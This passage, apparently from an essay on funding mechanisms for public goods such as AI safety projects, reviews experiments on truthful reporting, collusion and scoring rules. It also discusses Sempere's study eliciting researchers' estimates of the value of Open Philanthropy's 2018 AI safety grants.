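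Truthful mechanisms have done better in later tests, but the results are mixed. Homma and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Healy that compared five ways of funding a public good in groups of five. The most efficient was a relative of the pivotal mechanism, designed for projects of variable size. In their own experiment, Homma and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with ordinary voluntary contributions, which the organiser returned if they fell short. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one person and 13 to the other, and both knew this. The pivotal mechanism funded the project more often, but voluntary contributions were more efficient overall and less likely to leave someone worse off.

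Part of that result would hold even if everybody were honest, so explaining the rule better would not remove that part. With equal shares of 10, the first person pays 10 for something worth 9. The second pays 10 plus a charge of 1, because her report changed the decision. The project should have made the pair better off by 2, but the charge wastes half of that.

### Telling the causes apart

A donor may give a false report because she is trying to pay less, doesn't realise that honesty would serve her better, has no settled number in mind, or is thinking about who will read it. The cause can't be identified from the number alone, so an experimenter has to change something that should matter for one cause and see whether the reports change.

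Better explanations help people who are confused. Besides the payoff tables, evidence for this comes from second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is the best strategy there too, yet people often bid more than the item is worth to them. In *行動メカニズム・デザインに関する概説*, an overview of behavioural mechanism design, Kawagoe reports that more bidders bid honestly when Masuda and colleagues told them in advance that honesty was best. Confusion may not explain all of the overbidding. Kawagoe also mentions work that attributes it to spite, since a bidder who expects to lose can still make the winner pay more.

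Deliberate lying should increase when people have a better chance to profit from it. Gantner and colleagues tested this with 80 people at the University of Innsbruck, in groups of five that used the pivotal mechanism for ten rounds. Three members of each group shared one set of values and the other two shared another. One project would cost each of the three 20 and bring each of the two 40, for a total gain of 20. If each of the three claimed it would cost them 60, they could block it and none of them would pay a charge. All participants had payoff tables and knew everyone's values.

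Half of the groups could not communicate, and they showed little sign of such collusion, even after several rounds. In the other half, members with the same values could chat anonymously before they reported. They colluded, and did so more as the rounds went on. Both halves had the same instructions and tables, so better understanding of the rule can't explain the difference. The members who chatted had found a lie that worked and agreed to tell it. Foundation staff who discuss applicants with each other are in much the same position as these members.

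Knowing how others voted can also affect whether people vote honestly. Gantner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kube and Puppe (2009) on the Borda count, which gives options points according to how high each voter ranks them. Voters can often gain by giving a false ranking, but surprisingly few did so when they knew only the other voter's preferences. Many more did when they also knew how the other voter had voted.

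None of these experiments can detect a donor who has no number to report, because the experimenter gives each participant her value. They also provide little evidence about reports as public signals, because participants were anonymous and those in Innsbruck saw only the total of the reports. Other people also read the value a foundation states for a real project. A high figure may encourage other donors to give, and a low one may embarrass a grantee that the foundation hopes to work with later. In the S-process, Mowshowitz worried that people would take his silence about a grant for approval, which is a small piece of evidence that evaluators think about such readers. To measure the effect, a funder could compare the scores that the same evaluators give under their own names and in secret.

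### Nine grants and six researchers

For donors with no settled number, the best evidence comes from real grants. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers how much difference each of nine grants had made after a few years, compared with the others. The grants ranged from about $100,000 to $1.1 million and included support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a fellowship for AI students and research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. Sempere picked researchers whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about the grants.

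Five of the six made their first estimates by two methods. In one, an app showed them pairs of grants, and they stated how many times as valuable one was as the other. They could give a range, such as 1 to 10. The app then worked out a value for each grant from the answers, even if they were inconsistent. In the other, they sorted the grants into categories, compared each grant with a reference grant from its category, and then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.

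The same person often gave very different answers under the two methods. Each method produced a range meant to contain the true value with 90% probability, but in 19 of 45 cases the two ranges for a grant didn't overlap. This happened for one of nine grants with one researcher and six of nine with another. Nobody's money depended on the answers, so the researchers had no obvious reason to lie.

Some of the inconsistency may be due to the questions. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, and he wasn't sure he had made clear whether people should estimate a grant's actual or expected value. But donors filling in a form for a funding mechanism would face similar ambiguities, probably with less time. Each of Sempere's participants spent two to three hours on the nine grants, including an hour of discussion.

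The researchers each gave a best guess after seeing their two sets of estimates side by side. Many attributed most of the value to one grant. One researcher attributed 71% of the total to the Oxford research and 21% to a scholarship grant for two students, which left 8% for the other seven grants. Most of the researchers agreed that several grants were nearly worthless, but they disagreed about whether a grant could have done harm.

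About a month later, the researchers discussed the grants and made new estimates. Sempere describes these as mostly in agreement because the ranges now overlapped, but wide ranges overlap easily. For one grant, a researcher gave a range from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any positive estimate. Another researcher's range for the same grant started at −16, which allows that the grant did harm.

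The researchers' estimates may also have moved closer together because they learned the same facts from one another or because they deferred to whoever sounded most confident. Sempere considers their agreement a weak but positive sign of accuracy and suggests that a second group could check it by making independent estimates.

He also tried a more explicit method, multiplying the probabilities of the steps by which a project might reduce risk. For the Oxford group, he guessed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that, if this happened, it would happen in Britain, a 90% chance that the builder would be DeepMind, and an improvement from 50% to 55% in the chance that it would go well. He put the total reduction in existential risk at 0.081%, but his inputs multiply to 0.162%. He seems to have included the initial 50% as an extra factor. When he replaced the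 single guesses with ranges, he got 0.52%.

Writing out the steps showed where the number came from, though it didn't make the number stable. A reader can find the mistake or object to the 30%, which they couldn't do with a bare claim that the grant was worth 3.3 times as much as the next one.

Any mechanism that makes fine distinctions has a problem if donors can't give a stable number. In the $3.0 million example, the donors' combined value is only 20% above the cost. If C gives a different estimate when comparing pairs of projects than when sorting them into categories, the choice of method could decide whether the suite goes ahead. In *Design Science*, Saijo (2004) objects more generally to truthful mechanisms because people find it hard to convey even part of what they want. He recalls the economist Leif Johansen's 1977 argument that governments had almost never chosen public goods by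 asking people to reveal their preferences.

### The same score for opposite reasons

Even a donor's stable valuation of a project may be hard to interpret, because it depends on both what she wants and what she believes. Suppose that C values the suite at $0.8 million because she is 80% sure that developers will act on the results, which would be worth $1.0 million to her. Another donor, D, also values the suite at $0.8 million, but she cares much more about the outcome and expects the suite to fail. She thinks there is only a 10% chance that developers will act on the results, which would be worth $8.0 million to her.

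If C and D are the only donors, their values add up to $1.6 million and they shouldn't buy the suite for $3.0 million. But if they compare their evidence and both settle on a probability of 45%, halfway between their original figures, the suite is worth $0.45 million to C and $3.6 million to D. The total is then $4.05 million, and they should buy it. If the evidence instead convinces them both that D was right, the total falls to $0.9 million. No mechanism based only on their two reports of $0.8 million can distinguish these cases.

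The two donors would also want different grants. A campaign that made developers ten percentage points more likely to act on the results would be worth $0.1 million to C and $0.8 million to D. An evaluator who averaged their scores, as the synthetic mean recommender does in the S-process, could not tell that D is the donor to ask for money.

It therefore makes sense to ask for the probability and the value separately. An organiser can reward honest answers about the probability with a proper scoring rule, which pays forecasters so that each does best on average by reporting what she really believes. The best-known one dates from 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts. It penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between her forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is q and reports r,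 she expects a penalty of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when r equals q. Suppose C is paid $10,000 minus $10,000 times the penalty. She expects $8,400 if she reports her true estimate of 80%, and $7,500 if she reports 50%.

The reward is far too small to keep C honest if her forecast also affects what she pays. Reporting a probability of 50% lowers her reported value for the suite to $0.5 million. If A, B and C are charged in proportion to their reported values, C's payment falls from $0.67 million to $0.45 million, so she gives up $900 to save $0.21 million. The organiser would need a prize of well over $2 million to make the lie unprofitable. It would be cheaper to get the probabilities from forecasters who don't have to pay for the project.

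Forecasts about the suite's effects also can't be scored unless somebody builds it. If a donor's low forecast stops the project from going ahead, that forecast is never tested. An organiser can instead ask questions that will be settled either way, such as whether developers act on an existing test, but these may be less relevant.

No later event can check the other part of C's report, the $1.0 million, because it is a statement of value. If developers act on the results, this proves her forecast right but doesn't show how much she cares. An organiser can only judge that by what she gives up, and free-riding makes her payments an unreliable measure of it.

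### Making honesty easier to recognise

Kawagoe's overview describes obvious strategyproofness, a stricter kind of truthfulness that the economist Shengwu Li defined in 2017. A mechanism has this property if, at the point where being honest and lying would first require a donor to act differently, the worst result that can follow from honesty is at least as good as the best that can follow from the lie. The donor then doesn't have to work through everything others might do.

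Kawagoe shows that a second-price auction fails this test. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder. If she bids $10, at worst she loses and gains nothing. If she bids $11, at best she wins and pays, say, $8. Honesty is still the better strategy, but she can see this only by comparing the two bids case by case. She never has to do this in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left. While the price is below $10, dropping out gains her nothing, and staying in can't lose her money as long as she drops out at $10. Experiments by John Kagel and colleagues in 1987 had already found that people were much more likely to bid honestly in rising auctions.

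The pivotal mechanism fails in the same way. With a cost share of $1.0 million, A's honest report can leave her with no gain, while an exaggerated one might bring her the full $0.8 million. Kuzmics and Steg's rule, which uses fixed prices and vetoes, avoids this failure. If A's price is $1.6 million and the suite is worth $1.8 million to her, the worst that can happen after she accepts is that somebody else vetoes it. She would then gain nothing, which is also the most she could gain by vetoing it herself.

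Serizawa's rule for projects of variable size would also pass with a small change. The organiser could raise the budget step by step, with equal cost shares, instead of collecting sealed requests. The increases would stop at the first objection. In the logarithmic example, C would object at $2.4 million. She has no reason to object earlier, because each step brings the budget closer to the one she wants and she can still stop it later. These conclusions about donors follow from Li's definition, not from experiments.

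Both rules give up some efficiency in exchange for this clarity. Some problems have no obviously strategyproof rule. Kawagoe mentions a proof of this for rules that match two groups of people, such as men and women who want to marry, so that no two people would prefer each other to their assigned partners. He concludes that attempts to design mechanisms for people who don't see the best strategy have not succeeded so far.

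An obvious rule also does little to help a donor who doesn't know what the project is worth to her. It may make her task a little easier, since she only has to decide whether the suite is worth $1.6 million, not whether it is worth $1.7 million or $1.9 million. A coarser question, such as whether she would be happy for her money to go to a project, is easier still. Such approvals also allow a truthful rule that sends each donor's money only to projects she accepts, as the section on distribution rules explained.

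Sempere's results give some reason to think people would answer such questions more consistently. The researchers broadly agreed on which grants were nearly worthless, even though their numbers varied. Some also found it less painful to divide 100 points among the grants than to compare them in pairs. But Sempere didn't ask for approvals, so this remains a guess. Approvals also don't distinguish A's $1.8 million from C's $0.8 million, and the organiser needs that difference to divide the cost.

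### Secrecy, honesty and reputation

The Borda count experiment suggests that donors should submit their reports at the same time and without seeing anyone else's. The S-process, by contrast, shows recommenders a close approximation of the final grants while they can still change their curves. Keeping the reports secret afterwards also gives donors less reason to use them as public signals. But secrecy does little to stop donors from colluding if they talk to each other beforehand. In Innsbruck, nobody saw another person's report, and the groups with the chat still colluded.

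To prevent this, an organiser would have to keep donors from talking, which would also keep them from learning from each other. C and D in the last example can't find out that they disagree about the facts unless they discuss them. One compromise is to discuss the evidence openly and then collect the values in secret, although the organiser can't stop the discussion from turning to who will pay.

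People may also be more honest than the theory assumes. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* reports an experiment, framed as a political reform, in which aversion to lying affected how well a mechanism worked. Rewording the same mechanism could make it more efficient. A rule that produces the efficient result only if people tell the truth can do better than the best rule designed for people who lie whenever it benefits them. A foundation officer might readily understate a project's value in a box marked "bid", but hesitate to sign the sentence "this project is worth at most $0.3 million to us". The organiser could easily try such wording.

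It would probably work less well with a donor who has no clear number in mind. If C doesn't know whether the suite is worth $0.3 million or $0.8 million, she can report the lower figure without feeling she has lied.

Repeated rounds don't reliably teach people to be honest. Attiyeh and colleagues saw no improvement. In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, about nine in ten pairs reached an equilibrium in the later rounds of the pivotal mechanism, but for many it was not the honest one. Saijo reports that Groves and Ledyard's mechanism, in which donors have to find the equilibrium, took several hundred rounds to settle down in the laboratory, and he thinks even 100 would be too many for practical use. Foundations that met quarterly would need 25 years to complete 100 rounds.

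Unlike the anonymous participants in these experiments, real donors also have reputations. If a donor says that a team has raised enough money and this turns out to be false, the others can trust her less next year. But they can't tell when she reports a value that is slightly too low. Donors who expect to meet again can also keep promises that they would otherwise break, including promises to misreport together. In Innsbruck, the groups that could talk got better at colluding each time they practised.
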